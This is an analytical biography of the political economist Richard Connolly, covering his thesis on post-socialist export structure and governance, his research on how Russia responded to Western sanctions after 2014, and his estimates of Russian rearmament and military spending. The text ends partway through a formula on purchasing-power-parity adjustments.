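# Richard Connolly: career and work on the Russian economy and defence industry

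## Career and early research at Birmingham

Richard Connolly is a British political economist who studies Russia's economy and defence industry. He trained and taught at the University of Birmingham and now runs a consultancy, Eastern Advisory Group. Governments and journalists consult him on how far Western sanctions have damaged Russia and how many weapons it can build. He had published on both subjects before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made them urgent. Oxford Analytica's staff biography, *Dr Richard Connolly*, lists articles he has written for the Washington Post, the Times and Foreign Affairs, and says he has been quoted in the Economist, Bloomberg and the New York Times.

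### Posts

Connolly received his doctorate in 2009 from Birmingham's Centre for Russian and East European Studies, later renamed the Centre for Russian, European and Eurasian Studies (CREES). Until 2011 he held a postdoctoral fellowship from CEELBAS, a British university consortium for East European studies, and worked on knowledge-based economic development in Russia and its neighbours. Birmingham appointed him Lecturer in Political Economy in October 2011. He was also a visiting professor on a master's programme in public policy at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration in Moscow. His early career is the best documented, thanks to a biography from the European Leadership Network, a security policy group.

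He later became a senior lecturer, then co-director of CREES, then its director. An undated author note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists him as co-director, editor of the journal *Post-Communist Economies* and an associate fellow of Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute. The bookseller LoveReading lists him as director on its page *Books By Richard (University of Birmingham) Connolly*. That page dates from when his 2018 book on sanctions was his latest, so he probably became director before his next book came out in 2020. None of these biographies gives start or end dates for the senior posts, the editorship or the Chatham House fellowship, or names the degrees he took before his doctorate.

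By February 2021 Connolly was director of Eastern Advisory Group, a consultancy, which he combines with several part-time affiliations. He is a Senior Associate Fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, and an Adjunct Senior Fellow in the Transatlantic Security Program of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, according to CNAS's *Richard Connolly*. He also leads coverage of Russia and Eurasia at Oxford Analytica, a firm that sells political and economic analysis. RUSI's *Dr Richard Connolly* lists his specialisms as sanctions, the defence, financial and energy sectors, and *reiderstvo*, the criminal seizure of companies. His new book, *The Kalashnikov Economy*, is scheduled for 2026, according to the same profile.

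### Clients and funders

In *Red Star Rising?*, Connolly (2026) describes his clients as NATO, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, private companies, and government ministries and militaries in Britain, other European countries and the United States. He names no individual ministry or company, so an outsider can't match a client to a finding.

The Russia Strategic Initiative, a research programme of US European Command, has paid for several of Connolly's studies. In 2025 it funded *Red Star Rising?*, his report on Russian rearmament. The contents page carries a standard disclaimer that the report's views do not necessarily represent those of the US Department of War or the US government. Because a military headquarters has a stake in how strong its main adversary looks, later parts of this account check the estimates against other people's.

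### The 2009 thesis

In his doctoral thesis, *Economic Structure and Social Order Development in Post-Socialist Europe*, Connolly (2009) studied why countries that left Soviet-type socialism at about the same time ended up with such different politics. He looked for the answer in what they exported.

He took his terms from the American scholars Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast. In a limited-access order, a ruling coalition restricts who may compete in politics and business. This creates rents, meaning profits above what a competitive market would allow, which the coalition shares out to keep powerful people loyal. Such a country may hold elections and have a commercial code, but it applies the rules less strictly to insiders. In an open-access order, anyone may start a firm, a party or a pressure group, and the same rules bind everyone. Rents still arise, usually from inventions,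 but competition then reduces them. North and his colleagues argued that open politics would not last long alongside a closed economy, or the reverse, because the political and economic systems sustain each other. They called this relationship the "double balance".

That doesn't explain where the competition comes from, which is the question Connolly tried to answer. In an oil-exporting economy, extraction needs a great deal of capital, the equipment has no other use, and a few very large firms do most of the business. Those firms have a strong incentive to press the state for protection and, because there are few of them, can easily act together. The state depends on them for revenue, so it has a strong incentive to control them. Whether the firms capture the state or the state captures the firms, money and power end up in the same hands. An economy that sells machinery, electronics, furniture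 and food has more firms with more varied interests, so no single lobby can dominate. Connolly expected this variety to reach politics through political parties, civic groups, business associations and direct dealings between companies and officials.

His hypothesis, then, was that diverse and technologically advanced exports, sold by firms that really compete, help an open-access order to develop.

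### Testing it on nineteen countries

The sample covered nineteen post-socialist countries, from the Czech Republic to Kyrgyzstan. Twelve were former Soviet republics, including the three Baltic states, and the other seven were in Central and Eastern Europe.

 

Connolly measured social order by averaging three of the World Bank's governance indicators, each scored from −2.5 to +2.5: voice and accountability, rule of law, and control of corruption. The indicators draw on surveys and expert assessments, and critics had already complained that they give too much weight to the opinions of business people and are hard to compare over time. He thought the first complaint was weak but took the second more seriously, because each country's score is relative to the world average.

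For exports he built his own index. He sorted 260 export categories by the technology needed to make them and worked out T, the share that counted as medium or high technology. He then took K, a measure of how far a country's mix of exports departs from the world's mix, and combined the two:

Index = ((1 − K) + T) / 2

A high score means varied, sophisticated exports. In 2006 Hungary came top with 0.73 and Azerbaijan bottom with 0.16.

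The export index for 2006 and the social-order score for 2007 correlate strongly, at 0.80, or 0.88 without Belarus. But the countries with the best scores also tended to be richer, closer to Germany and, by 2007, inside the European Union. Connolly therefore tested his index against six rival explanations: income per head in 1990, foreign investment, the way the old regime ended, the break-up of the communist elite, the choice of a parliamentary or presidential system, and the openness of the first election.

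Taken alone, the export index and the first election each account for about 63 per cent of the variation in social order, barely more than foreign investment (61 per cent) or the break-up of the elite (60 per cent). The better evidence for Connolly comes from the models that combine several explanations, where the export index stayed statistically significant all four times he included it. But its estimated effect fell by roughly half, and the parliamentary-or-presidential variable also stayed significant every time. The four political variables, without exports, already explained 77 per cent of the variation. His best model explained 84 per cent, but it used five variables on nineteen data points, which is a small sample for that many variables.

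According to a footnote, current income per head correlates with social order at 0.83, slightly more strongly than exports do, yet the regressions include only income in 1990. That choice can be defended because politics in 2007 can't have caused income in 1990. The export index dates from 2006, however, so the same defence doesn't apply to it.

A tougher test is whether countries whose exports changed also changed politically. Calculated from the thesis's tables, the correlation between changes in the export index and the social-order score from 1997–98 to 2006–07 is only about 0.43, and about 0.23 without Belarus. Poland's export index rose the most, but its social-order score fell by 0.37. Nine years may be too short for the effect to appear, and small movements in the World Bank scores mean little, but this is much weaker support than the headline correlation.

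### Russia, Belarus, Romania and Estonia

Connolly meant the case studies to show how the mechanism worked. He interviewed experts and members of the elite for the Russian, Belarusian and Estonian chapters.

| Country | Export index, 1997 | Export index, 2006 | Social order, 1998 | Social order, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.77 | −0.97 |
| Belarus | 0.66 | 0.51 | −0.77 | −1.26 |
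| Romania | 0.46 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Estonia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Russia fits the general argument well but fits the export index poorly. Under Boris Yeltsin, a few private financial-industrial groups controlled the main exports and traded favours with the state. Under Vladimir Putin, the state became dominant. By December 2007 Dmitry Medvedev, then a first deputy prime minister, chaired Gazprom, and Igor Sechin of the Kremlin staff chaired Rosneft. The state arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, had bought into the carmaker AvtoVAZ and the titanium producer VSMPO-Avisma. Control of the exporters had changed, but the index, which doesn't measure control, stayed at 0.27. Connolly acknowledged that Russia's political decline might have several sufficient causes.

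A companion chapter on the Soviet Union makes the more modest and, I think, more convincing claim that oil income let Soviet leaders put off reform, and that the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s helps explain when they attempted it.

Belarus's exports in 2006 were more varied and sophisticated than Latvia's or Bulgaria's, yet it had the lowest social-order score of all nineteen countries. Connolly's explanation is that the state owned most of the economy, so Belarus had many industries but very little competition within them, while cheap Russian fuel kept the system going. This is plausible, and it means that diverse exports alone are not enough to produce a high score.

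Romania did better after 1999, when the approach of EU membership drew in foreign investment and its exports diversified. But the EU was also pressing Romania directly on corruption. After a new anti-corruption prosecutor took office in 2005, the authorities charged more than 1,000 people and won over 400 convictions by 2007. The EU's influence could therefore explain both the foreign investment and the political improvement. That improvement was small in any case, and the rule-of-law score fell from −0.11 to −0.17, although Connolly's summary of the chapter credits Romania with progress on all three indicators.

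Connolly presents Estonia as a success. It inherited a fairly mixed industrial base, privatised quickly and let foreign investors in, and no single industry grew big enough to dictate government policy. It also had a strong independence movement and reformed its institutions almost at once. Connolly concedes that investors may have come because the institutions were already good.

### What the design can show about cause

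Connolly's data from nineteen countries at two points in time are enough to show that varied exports and open politics tend to occur together, even after accounting for a handful of obvious alternative explanations, but not which came first. The case studies help with the sequence. However, Connolly found weak parties and civic groups where social order was poor, and the voice and accountability score already counts freedom of association and a free media, so he was to some extent measuring the same thing twice.

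He acknowledged most of this in the thesis's conclusion. He described the real relationship as probably "far more circular or mutually constitutive" than his model, and accepted that the export index might be a proxy for privatisation, economic stabilisation or state-building. He also raised the case of China, which had diverse and fairly advanced exports but a firmly limited-access order. He suggested that the theory might hold only for some countries or periods, that the measure might be faulty, or that the political effect might take longer in rigid systems. The last explanation is risky for the theory unless it comes with a time limit, because otherwise no closed country with good exports could ever count as evidence against it.

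Routledge published the research as a book, *The Economic Sources of Social Order Development in Post-Socialist Eastern Europe*, dated 2013, though the publisher's record for the chapter *Belarus and Romania* dates the book to 2012. The chapters follow the order of the thesis. The publisher's description calls patterns of economic development "of crucial importance" in explaining the region's politics, which is a stronger claim than the thesis made. In the thesis, Connolly had called his conclusions preliminary and asked for further work on a much larger sample of countries and for detailed studies of single countries. His later books took the second approach, focusing on Russia.

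## Sanctions and the Russian economic system, 2014 to 2020

The United States, the European Union and their allies imposed sanctions on Russia in stages. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, they froze the assets of people and companies they held responsible and banned individuals from travelling. From that summer, as Russia intervened in eastern Ukraine, they also restricted three whole sectors of the economy. Connolly (2016), in *The Empire Strikes Back*, lists the main measures:

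- **Finance:** Western investors could no longer buy shares, or bonds with a maturity of more than 30 days, from some of the largest state banks and from named energy and defence companies.
- **Defence:** Western governments banned the arms trade with Russia and the export of "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products that can also serve in weapons or in making them.
- **Energy:** Western companies could no longer supply equipment, technology or services for oil projects in deep water, in the offshore Arctic or in "tight" rock, which holds oil that is hard to extract.

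The allies' sanctions differed. The United States made American companies stop work on the targeted energy projects immediately, while the EU let European companies continue existing contracts. Japan joined the financial and defence sanctions but not those on energy. In August 2014 Russia retaliated by banning many food imports from the EU, the United States and other countries.

### How a sanction passes through an economy

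Connolly got the idea for his book on sanctions from the energy specialist Mike Bradshaw, who suggested in the summer of 2014 that he study their impact on the Russian economy. The two applied for funding to examine the oil industry. Connolly recalls in *Russia's Response to Sanctions* (2018) that the bid failed, but he kept the idea of an in-depth study. In a talk at Oxford summarising the study a few months before the book was published, Connolly (2018) said that most scholars of sanctions had asked how often they work and against what kind of country, but few had asked how the target responds.

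Connolly distinguishes the impact of sanctions from their effectiveness, and the book is about impact, which he defines as an observable change in the target's political economy. Sanctions are effective if the governments imposing them get what they want, which might be a change in the target's behaviour, approval from their own voters or a warning to other countries. Sanctions can do a lot of damage without changing any policy, and they occasionally succeed while doing very little.

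The simplest theory of sanctions is that economic pain produces political gain. Connolly adds that the target's economic system determines how much pain there is and who feels it. He divides Russia's economy into four parts, which Šmejkal (2021) summarises in the review *Richard Connolly, Russia's Response to Sanctions*. Oil, gas and other resource companies compete abroad and earn the rents. A large group of manufacturers can't compete abroad, sell at home and often need subsidies. A smaller private sector operates under real competition. The state-dominated banks direct money where the state wants it. This model applies the concept of a limited-access order, from Connolly's thesis, to Russia.

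If Western banks refused to renew a loan to an oil company in a more open economy than Russia's, the company would have to find another lender, sell assets or cut its investment. In Russia, the state may own the company, control the biggest banks and hold large reserves. It can lend the money itself, press exporters to bring their dollars home, or look for a Chinese partner. Economists can then measure only the damage that remains after the state has responded. Each rescue also enlarges the state's role, so sanctions change the economic system even when the company survives.

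Connolly argued that Britain or the United States would need exceptional legislation to act in the same way. That is plausible, but the book covers only one sanctioned country. Comparing Russia with another, such as Iran, would test the argument better than contrasting it with unsanctioned ones.

### What Moscow did

Connolly groups Moscow's measures under three headings: securitisation, Russification and diversification.

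Securitisation means treating an economic question as one of national security, which justifies unusual state intervention. The Russian government had long seen weapons production this way. After 2014 it also began to treat bank cards as a security matter, and hurried to build a national payment system in case the West cut Russia off from the international ones. In *Security Above All*, Connolly (2016) described economic policy as part of a wider effort to insulate the country from threats at home and abroad.

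Russification covers the use of Russian capital and the replacement of foreign goods with Russian ones. In *Import Substitution and Economic Sovereignty in Russia*, a paper for Chatham House, Connolly and Hanson (2016) report that the government's import-substitution plan listed 2,059 projects in 19 branches of the economy for 2016 to 2020. Producers had come to rely more on imports, which rose from 8.5 per cent of their costs in 2006 to 14.7 per cent in 2013, and from 13.4 to 36.5 per cent in machine-building, according to a Russian study that Connolly and Hanson cite.

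Connolly and his co-author, the economist Philip Hanson, doubted that the plan would free Russia from its dependence on oil. Russian manufacturers sell mainly to Russian customers, whose spending rises and falls with oil revenue. A factory that makes tractors for Russian farms to replace imported ones is therefore still exposed to the oil price. Only industries that export would break the link. In December 2015 Vladimir Putin proposed exempting participating firms from profits tax and letting the state buy 30 per cent of their output without competitive tender, but he said the firms need not show any success in exporting.

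Connolly and Hanson nevertheless warned against dismissing the campaign as a repeat of Latin America's failed attempts, or as a stopgap that Moscow would drop along with the sanctions. They expected a rise in the oil price to test the campaign by strengthening the rouble and making imports cheap again. Movchan (2016), in *Ins and Outs of the Russian Economy*, called the pursuit of self-sufficiency a much bigger danger to Russia than the sanctions. Moscow had begun the campaign without good estimates of its costs. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *The Economics of Russian Import Substitution* (2016), nobody had quantified the effects before a study that year at CEFIR, a Moscow research centre.

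Diversification means finding other partners, above all in Asia. Russian firms sought lenders, customers and suppliers in China, India and the Gulf. Connolly and Hanson called this "conditional re-globalization", meaning that Moscow wanted to change its trading terms and partners where it could, not retreat from world trade. The Russian food embargo also shifted trade to other partners, though nobody had planned this. An early assessment on the website E-International Relations found that Russian output of the banned foods had not risen dramatically, while Argentina, Brazil, China, Chile and Turkey had gained market share.

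Some of what Connolly counts as Russia's response to sanctions would probably have happened without them. Import-substitution legislation began before the West announced its sectoral measures, and Connolly said in Oxford that officials were discussing the policy even before the annexation of Crimea. Russia and China had negotiated for years over a gas pipeline and signed a deal within about two months of the annexation, also before the sectoral measures. The Russian government may have been preparing for sanctions it expected, or speeding up plans it already had.

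### Energy, from restriction to result

Before 2014, Russian oil companies had formed joint ventures with Exxon, Shell, BP and Norway's Statoil to explore the Arctic and tight-oil formations. Most Russian oil came from established fields in Western Siberia, which these new areas were supposed to replace. Western governments therefore chose a slow-acting restriction that left current production alone but withheld the technology needed to develop the new areas.

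Money was the more urgent problem, and at the end of 2014 the government used public funds to help Rosneft, the largest oil company, which was short of capital. Officials then set targets for making particular kinds of oil equipment in Russia, subsidised that production, and paid for new ships and rigs. By 2018 progress was good on some targets and slow on others. Companies also bought equipment abroad, and the EU's share of Russia's oil and gas equipment imports fell while China's rose. Kazakhstan and Belarus suddenly began to export such equipment to Russia, and Connolly strongly suspected that some of it was Western equipment rerouted through those countries. Chinese lenders provided capital for a liquefied gas plant at Yamal in the Arctic after sanctions hit its owners.

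Russian oil production and exports grew until the end of 2016, when Moscow agreed with other producers to limit output. Investment grew faster in oil and gas than elsewhere in the economy. Joint ventures with American partners stalled, but those with European partners continued under the EU's exemption for existing contracts. Some companies got around the rules by reclassifying shale deposits as limestone.

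The production figures are weak evidence that Russia had adapted, because the sanctions didn't cover fields already in production. Connolly acknowledged that the sanctions were meant to affect output later. Šmejkal also criticises Connolly for counting the substitutes for Western technology without asking how good they are. If Chinese or Russian equipment can't open up difficult fields, the harm to output will appear only when the old ones run down. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise stressed the accumulating effects on the energy sector. Crawford's later assessment, in *Post-Soviet Russian oil and gas part 2* (2024), is closer to Connolly's. He judged that the 2014 measures had created some challenges but "no serious roadblocks" to deals and development.

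The joint ventures are more informative because American and European partners faced the same Russian state and the same oil price but different sanctions, and only the American projects stopped. The projects differed in other ways too, so the comparison is not conclusive. It does suggest that the strict version of the sanctions worked as intended on the activity it covered, and that Russia's resilience in energy was due in part to European leniency as well as to its own economic system.

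### Defence and finance

The arms embargo could do only limited harm because Russia and the West had never traded many weapons. France cancelled the sale of two Mistral helicopter carriers, but Connolly cites a Kremlin aide's figure of more than $13 billion for Russian arms exports in 2014, with India the biggest customer. A rearmament programme that predated the sanctions also kept Russian factories busy. Military spending was 4.5 per cent of GDP in 2014, and the government planned to raise it to 5.4 per cent in 2015.

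Components were a bigger problem, and Ukraine's ban on sales to Russia hurt more than most Western measures. Ukrainian factories had made engines for Russian ships and helicopters. Russia built new plants to replace them. The helicopter engine plants were running by early 2018, but the ship engine plants were still not ready, which delayed several frigates for the navy.

Russia appeared to replace its suppliers of electronic components more quickly. In 2013 China was the largest supplier and EU countries held the next four places. Within about four years no EU country was in the top five, and Indonesia had climbed from 31st place to second. Connolly wondered whether the Indonesian supplies were really Dutch components that had been rerouted. If so, Russia had found new middlemen but still depended on European manufacturers.

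Western governments aimed their financial sanctions at an old weakness, Russia's small pool of domestic savings and its reliance on foreign capital during investment booms. Russia's central bank lent to important companies, and officials told the heads of the largest exporters to bring their foreign currency home. The worst disruption came at the end of 2014 and then faded. Capital flows swung less than they had in the crisis of 2008–09, or in 2013, when Rosneft did a large deal with BP and Cyprus had a banking crisis. By early 2018 investors saw less risk in Russia than they had before the sanctions. The pattern of gross foreign direct investment hardly changed, although much of this investment was Russian money returning through Cyprus and the British Virgin Islands.

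Large, well-connected companies could still borrow, but small and medium-sized firms in ordinary industries often couldn't. These were the firms that Western governments would have most liked to see grow. The state had therefore protected sanctioned companies partly at the expense of unsanctioned ones. A study of three targeted sectors will tend to miss this harm, so the book's finding of modest damage is better supported for those sectors than for the economy as a whole.

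### Sanctions or oil?

Urals crude, Russia's main export blend, sold for around $110 a barrel until June 2014 and for $47 at the end of January 2015. Oil brought in about half of federal revenue, and its price collapsed in the same months that the sectoral sanctions took effect. Growth had already been slowing for years. Connolly (2015) argued in *Troubled Times* that cheap oil and the Ukraine crisis had only made an existing decline worse. Dabrowski (2015) agrees in *The Systemic Roots of Russia's Recession* that Russia was stagnating in 2013, before either shock.

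Connolly called it "near impossible" to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the fall in oil prices, and he distrusted the precise figures that politicians gave. In November 2014 the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, put the cost of sanctions at $40 billion and that of lower oil prices at about $100 billion. Five months later Putin said that sanctions had cost $160 billion. Connolly instead offered two pieces of indirect evidence.

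Most economists who made forecasts around March 2014, without allowing for sanctions or an oil crash, expected Russia to grow by less than the 0.6 per cent it achieved that year. Connolly noted that the forecasts may have been poor. A bigger problem with using this comparison to judge the sectoral sanctions is that they covered less than half of 2014, so most of any damage would have come in 2015.

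Connolly also cited a correlation of 0.96 between the oil price and the rouble from January 2013 to May 2015. He concluded that oil was the best single explanation for the currency's fall, and he was probably right. But any two series that both collapsed in late 2014 would correlate strongly, and sanctions were imposed in the same period, so the correlation can't rule out that they contributed.

Connolly and Hanson add a rule of thumb from two economists writing in the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*: a $10 fall in the oil price lowers Russian GDP by 0.8 per cent over a year. The price fell by about $50 between mid-2014 and mid-2015, so

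(50 / 10) × 0.8 per cent = 4 per cent.

According to Dabrowski, GDP was down by 2.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2015 and 4.6 per cent in the second, compared with a year earlier. Lower oil prices could account for nearly all of this decline if their effect is counted separately from that of sanctions, but the two shocks interacted. A country can spread the effects of an oil slump over several years by borrowing abroad, and sanctions had removed much of Russia's ability to do so. Rosneft's cash shortage in late 2014 resulted from both the oil slump and sanctions.

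Connolly said he couldn't separate the effects of sanctions from those of cheap oil for the economy as a whole, and he was right. It is fair to conclude that oil mattered more. Looking at single sectors helps to separate the effects, especially where the sanctions differed, as with the joint ventures. It doesn't show which policies were a response to sanctions, because, as Šmejkal points out, Moscow was also reacting to cheap oil.

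### Verdicts on the book

R. P. Peters, writing in the American review magazine *Choice*, found that Connolly "persuasively explains" how the authorities brought about a recovery by 2016. Šmejkal praised the clear treatment of theory but thought the message "rather optimistic for Russia" and possibly premature. That complaint is reasonable about the evidence, which covers only about three years, but less fair to the conclusion, where Connolly warned that the measures which protected the economy had also entrenched its structure and might leave it less competitive and innovative. He had made a similar point in a newspaper comment in March 2015, writing that victory in Crimea might worsen Russia's prospects for long-term development (Connolly 2015).

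Connolly did not say in the book whether he thought sanctions were effective, but he did in Oxford. He thought they had satisfied Western voters but hadn't changed Russian policy on Crimea or the Donbas, and had shown other countries how to withstand sanctions. Some replied that sanctions had stopped Russia from marching on Kyiv. Connolly said that nobody could know, but he suspected that Moscow had never planned to. Russia's attempt to take Kyiv in 2022 makes his suspicion about 2014 less convincing, but doesn't disprove it.

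### Five centuries in a short book

In 2018 Connolly explained why Russia's economic system coped well with a crisis. In *The Russian Economy: A Very Short Introduction* (Oxford University Press, 2020), he argued that much the same system explained why the country had remained poorer than its rivals for so long. He traced three forces back to the tsars: an excessive focus on security, a dominant state and a weak market.

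Ilya Voskoboynikov, an economist at HSE University in Moscow, reviewed the book for the economic history site EH.Net. Voskoboynikov (2020) lists four features that Connolly's "system" is meant to explain:

1. a weak legal system;
2. underdeveloped modern economic activities;
3. underdeveloped technology;
4. lower living standards than in the major developed economies.

The explanation starts with geography. Russia faced strong powers to the west and nomadic raiders to the south and east, with no mountains or coasts to mark its borders. Its rulers made the economy serve defence, and needed to raise money and men across a huge territory they couldn't administer directly. So they relied on agents, who were landowners and governors under the tsars and party officials under the Soviets. The agents delivered what the centre demanded, and in return the centre overlooked many of their abuses.

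That arrangement weakened the law, since people with local power could override it. People who might lose a business to an official had little reason to invest in machinery, training or inventions, and did better by cultivating connections and keeping competitors out. Productivity suffered, and living standards suffered as a result. To break the pattern, a ruler would have had to restrain the agents who supplied the revenue, which helps explain why it lasted.

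Connolly treats the Soviet planned economy as the extreme version of this system, and the economy under Putin as a hybrid. Markets returned in the 1990s, but the state then regained control of the most valuable sectors and distributed their income among politically important groups. The rescues of 2014 continued a long-standing practice of protecting large enterprises, which had little reason to become efficient if they could expect a rescue.

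Voskoboynikov recommends the book to economic historians because its simple, consistent framework helps to organise five centuries of facts. He mainly objects that Connolly is unclear about what "the state" is. Landlords had enormous power over their serfs, and party officials over collective farms, but the central government often couldn't control the landlords or the officials. In that sense the Russian state was both strong and weak, and calling it dominant hides this.

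He also complains that Connolly barely discusses the abolition of serfdom in 1861, although scholars link it and the court reforms that followed to faster growth. The omission matters because a system that stays the same for centuries can explain why Russia lagged, but not why it did much better in some periods than others. If legal reform made a real difference in the 1860s, the system was easier to change than the theory suggests.

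Voskoboynikov was more hopeful about the present. Russia in 2020 had an educated population, a middle class and low inflation, and he thought the state now cared about economic stability as well as security. He considered a return to Soviet-style planning very unlikely.

### The second edition

A second edition of *The Russian Economy* appeared in 2026 (Connolly, 2026). The Dutch bookseller Riemer lists it as available and dates it 27 August, while an American seller, Massive Bookshop, gives 25 November. It adds a new sixth chapter, "From pandemic to war", which brings the total to eight. The first edition's historical account stopped soon after Putin's fourth inauguration in 2018. The second edition otherwise keeps the original order, from the forces that shaped the economy to its prospects. No new chapter deals with serfdom or the reforms of the 1860s, but it is unclear from the contents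 list how far Connolly revised the older chapters.

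## Measuring Russia's defence industry, 2016 to 2021

Connolly argues that security comes first in the Russian economy. If so, the defence industry's output should show what the country gets in return. That output is hard to measure because the government classifies its armament programmes, publishes no consistent count of its weapons and keeps even its definition of a "modern" weapon secret. Connolly and his co-authors therefore counted deliveries, pieced together budgets and searched officials' statements.

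### Counting deliveries

At the end of 2010 Dmitry Medvedev, then president, approved a state armament programme to 2020, known as GPV 2020. It set aside 20.7 trillion roubles, about $700 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The aim was to raise the share of modern equipment in the armed forces from 15 per cent to at least 70 per cent. By the end of 2015, officials put the share at 47 per cent.

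In *Russian Rearmament* (2016), Connolly and Sendstad gave several reasons to distrust that percentage. Officials count upgraded Soviet designs as modern, and don't make clear whether the total includes weapons in storage. They can also raise the share without buying anything. If an army has 10,000 tanks, 2,000 of them modern, scrapping 1,000 old ones raises the modern share from 20 to 22 per cent.

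The two authors compared the programme's original targets with deliveries of newly built weapons, leaving out refurbished ones. Their delivery figures are estimates from the Centre for the Analysis of Strategic Technologies, a Moscow think tank that worked with them on the project.

| Weapon | Target for 2020 | Delivered by end of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Su-30SM fighter | 60 | 53 |
| Su-34 strike aircraft | 100 | 66 |
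| Su-35S fighter | 96 | 48 |
| T-50 fighter (later Su-57) | 70 | 5 prototypes |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | about 150 | 70 |
| Borei ballistic-missile submarine | 8 | 3 |
| Yasen attack submarine | 7 | 1 |
| Gorshkov and Grigorovich frigates | 12 | 0 |
| T-14 Armata tank | 2,300 | 20 prototypes |

These deliveries cover the first five years of the ten-year programme, but the government had planned to spend only about a third of the money by then. Delivering half of the Su-35S fighters was therefore a good result, while delivering 20 prototype tanks was a very poor one. Factories did well with designs from the 1990s or earlier, particularly where production lines were running before 2011. They struggled with new designs and with anything that needed Ukrainian parts.

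Procurement spending rose from 1 per cent of GDP in 2010 to 2.4 per cent in 2015, but weapons prices also rose quickly, so purchases grew less than spending did. Connolly and Sendstad attribute the price rises to secrecy, weak competition and the small role of foreign suppliers. The government tried capping profits at 20 to 25 per cent of a supplier's costs, without success. One likely reason is that such a cap rewards high costs. Under a 20 per cent cap, a firm whose costs rise from 100 million to 150 million roubles may increase its profit from 20 million to 30 million.

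The state had also merged hundreds of firms into large holding companies to make them more efficient, but the profitable firms often ended up subsidising the rest. Many still employed far more people than their Western rivals. In 2014 Lockheed Martin's sales were about $407,000 per worker, compared with $94,000 at the missile maker Almaz-Antey and less than $26,000 at the United Shipbuilding Corporation. These figures presumably use market exchange rates and so exaggerate the gap, for reasons Connolly set out three years later.

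Connolly and Sendstad still ranked the industry second only to America's in its ability to produce large quantities of fairly good weapons of every kind. They gave few output figures for other countries to support this, though they cited a projection that China would build about 50 combat aircraft in 2015, when Russia received 63. They also judged the industry's performance "good enough to serve Russia's wider strategic purposes", which included dominating its neighbours, fighting abroad and deterring NATO and China. This judgement is harder to test, because production figures don't show how many aircraft Russia would need to dominate a country such as Ukraine.

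### The programme to 2027

Vladimir Putin approved the next programme, GPV 2027, in December 2017. It allotted about 19 trillion roubles to the defence ministry and another trillion to factories and storage. Connolly and Boulègue (2018) reconstructed the programme's likely contents in *Russia's New State Armament Programme*, using budgets, contracts, news reports and officials' remarks.

They found that spending on the previous programme had fallen well short of its budget. Moscow spent about 9 trillion roubles on it between 2011 and 2017, an estimate that also appears on Riddle, a website about Russian affairs. At the 2017 pace, it would have spent another 4.5 trillion by 2020, for a total of 13.5 trillion, or 71 per cent of the planned 19 trillion. The new programme had about the same nominal budget, but inflation had roughly halved the value of the rouble since 2011. The new plan was therefore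 smaller in real terms and easier to pay for.

To test whether Russia could afford it, Connolly and Boulègue assumed that the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year, that military spending would settle at 4 per cent of GDP, and that weapons orders would keep their recent share of that spending, about 41 per cent. This gave roughly 17 trillion roubles by 2027, close to the target. Working backwards, total military spending over the ten years would be

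17 / 0.41 = about 41 trillion roubles.

The projection depends heavily on the 41 per cent share, which comes from the peak years of rearmament. The average for 2005 to 2016 was 30 per cent, which would yield only about 12 trillion roubles. But the projection appears to leave out inflation, so Moscow would probably have more roubles than projected, though each would buy less. The war has since made the 4 per cent assumption obsolete. Boulègue (2025), in *Russia’s struggle to modernize its military industry*, expected defence spending to exceed 6 per cent of GDP in 2025.

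The 2018 paper's evidence on modernisation is also doubtful. Connolly and Boulègue print a table showing what share of each of eight types of weapon was modern, and label the figures for 2013 to 2017 as actual results. But the 2013 and 2015 figures are the same as those Connolly and Sendstad had listed as the ministry's targets, and both tables cite the same ministry plan. They are probably targets, in which case they can't show that the real share rose every year. The table gives 37 per cent for aircraft in 2015, while the defence minister claimed 52 per cent for the air force that December.

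The paper's forecasts don't depend on that table. Connolly and Boulègue expected the army to get a larger share of the money and the navy a smaller one, with most of the money going on improved versions of older designs. They thought the forces might get about 100 T-14 tanks and few Su-57 fighters by 2027, and that the S-500 air defence system would probably not enter production. They also expected military research to remain weak, and Boulègue was still writing of "innovation stagnation" in 2025. In *Russia's Military*, a short summary for the National Interest, they concluded that Russia would feel more confident near its own borders but remain far from able to overwhelm larger, better-equipped rivals.

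Russia has since drafted a successor programme for 2027 to 2036, which was ready for approval in December 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Russia plans to modernise nuclear forces and defence industry*.

### What a rouble buys

At market exchange rates, Russia spent about $60 billion a year on its military in the late 2010s, roughly as much as Britain or France. Kofman and Connolly (2019), in *Why Russian Military Expenditure Is Much Higher Than Commonly Understood*, thought this figure made no sense given that Russia maintained more than a million personnel, developed hypersonic missiles and bought far more weapons than most European powers combined.

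Their explanation is that market exchange rates reflect the prices of goods that countries trade with one another. Russia pays its soldiers in roubles and buys most of its weapons from Russian factories, where wages and many other costs are lower than in the West. Kofman, a military analyst at the American research organisation CNA, and Connolly therefore preferred purchasing power parity, a conversion rate based on what each currency buys at home. The International Monetary Fund's implied rate was 23.4 roubles to the dollar, while the market rate was 65. Converting the budget into roubles at the market rate and back into dollars at the other gives:

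$60 billion × 65 = 3.9 trillion roubles

3.9 trillion / 23.4 = about $167 billion

That is 2.8 times the market-rate figure and within the range of $150 billion to $180 billion a year that Kofman and Connolly give for the previous five years. They thought hidden spending might bring the total to around $200 billion. On this basis, the United States spent about four times as much as Russia, rather than ten times. A month later, Acquisition Talk's interview with Connolly, *Russia’s military procurement with Richard Connolly* (2020), compared $61 billion with $160 billion.

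Their method also removes some misleading swings caused by exchange rates. When the rouble collapsed in 2014 and 2015, Russian military spending appeared to fall when measured in dollars, although it was growing quickly in roubles.

The main objection is that a general price level covers haircuts and rent as well as tanks. As VoxEU, an economics website, points out, general parity rates compare average prices, not military costs, and may overstate military spending. A Russian missile factory gets its labour cheaply, but it may pay world prices for microchips and machine tools. Suppose a share *s* of the budget goes on things at world prices. Then, in billions of dollars,

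real spending = 167 × (1 − *s*) + 60 × *s*.

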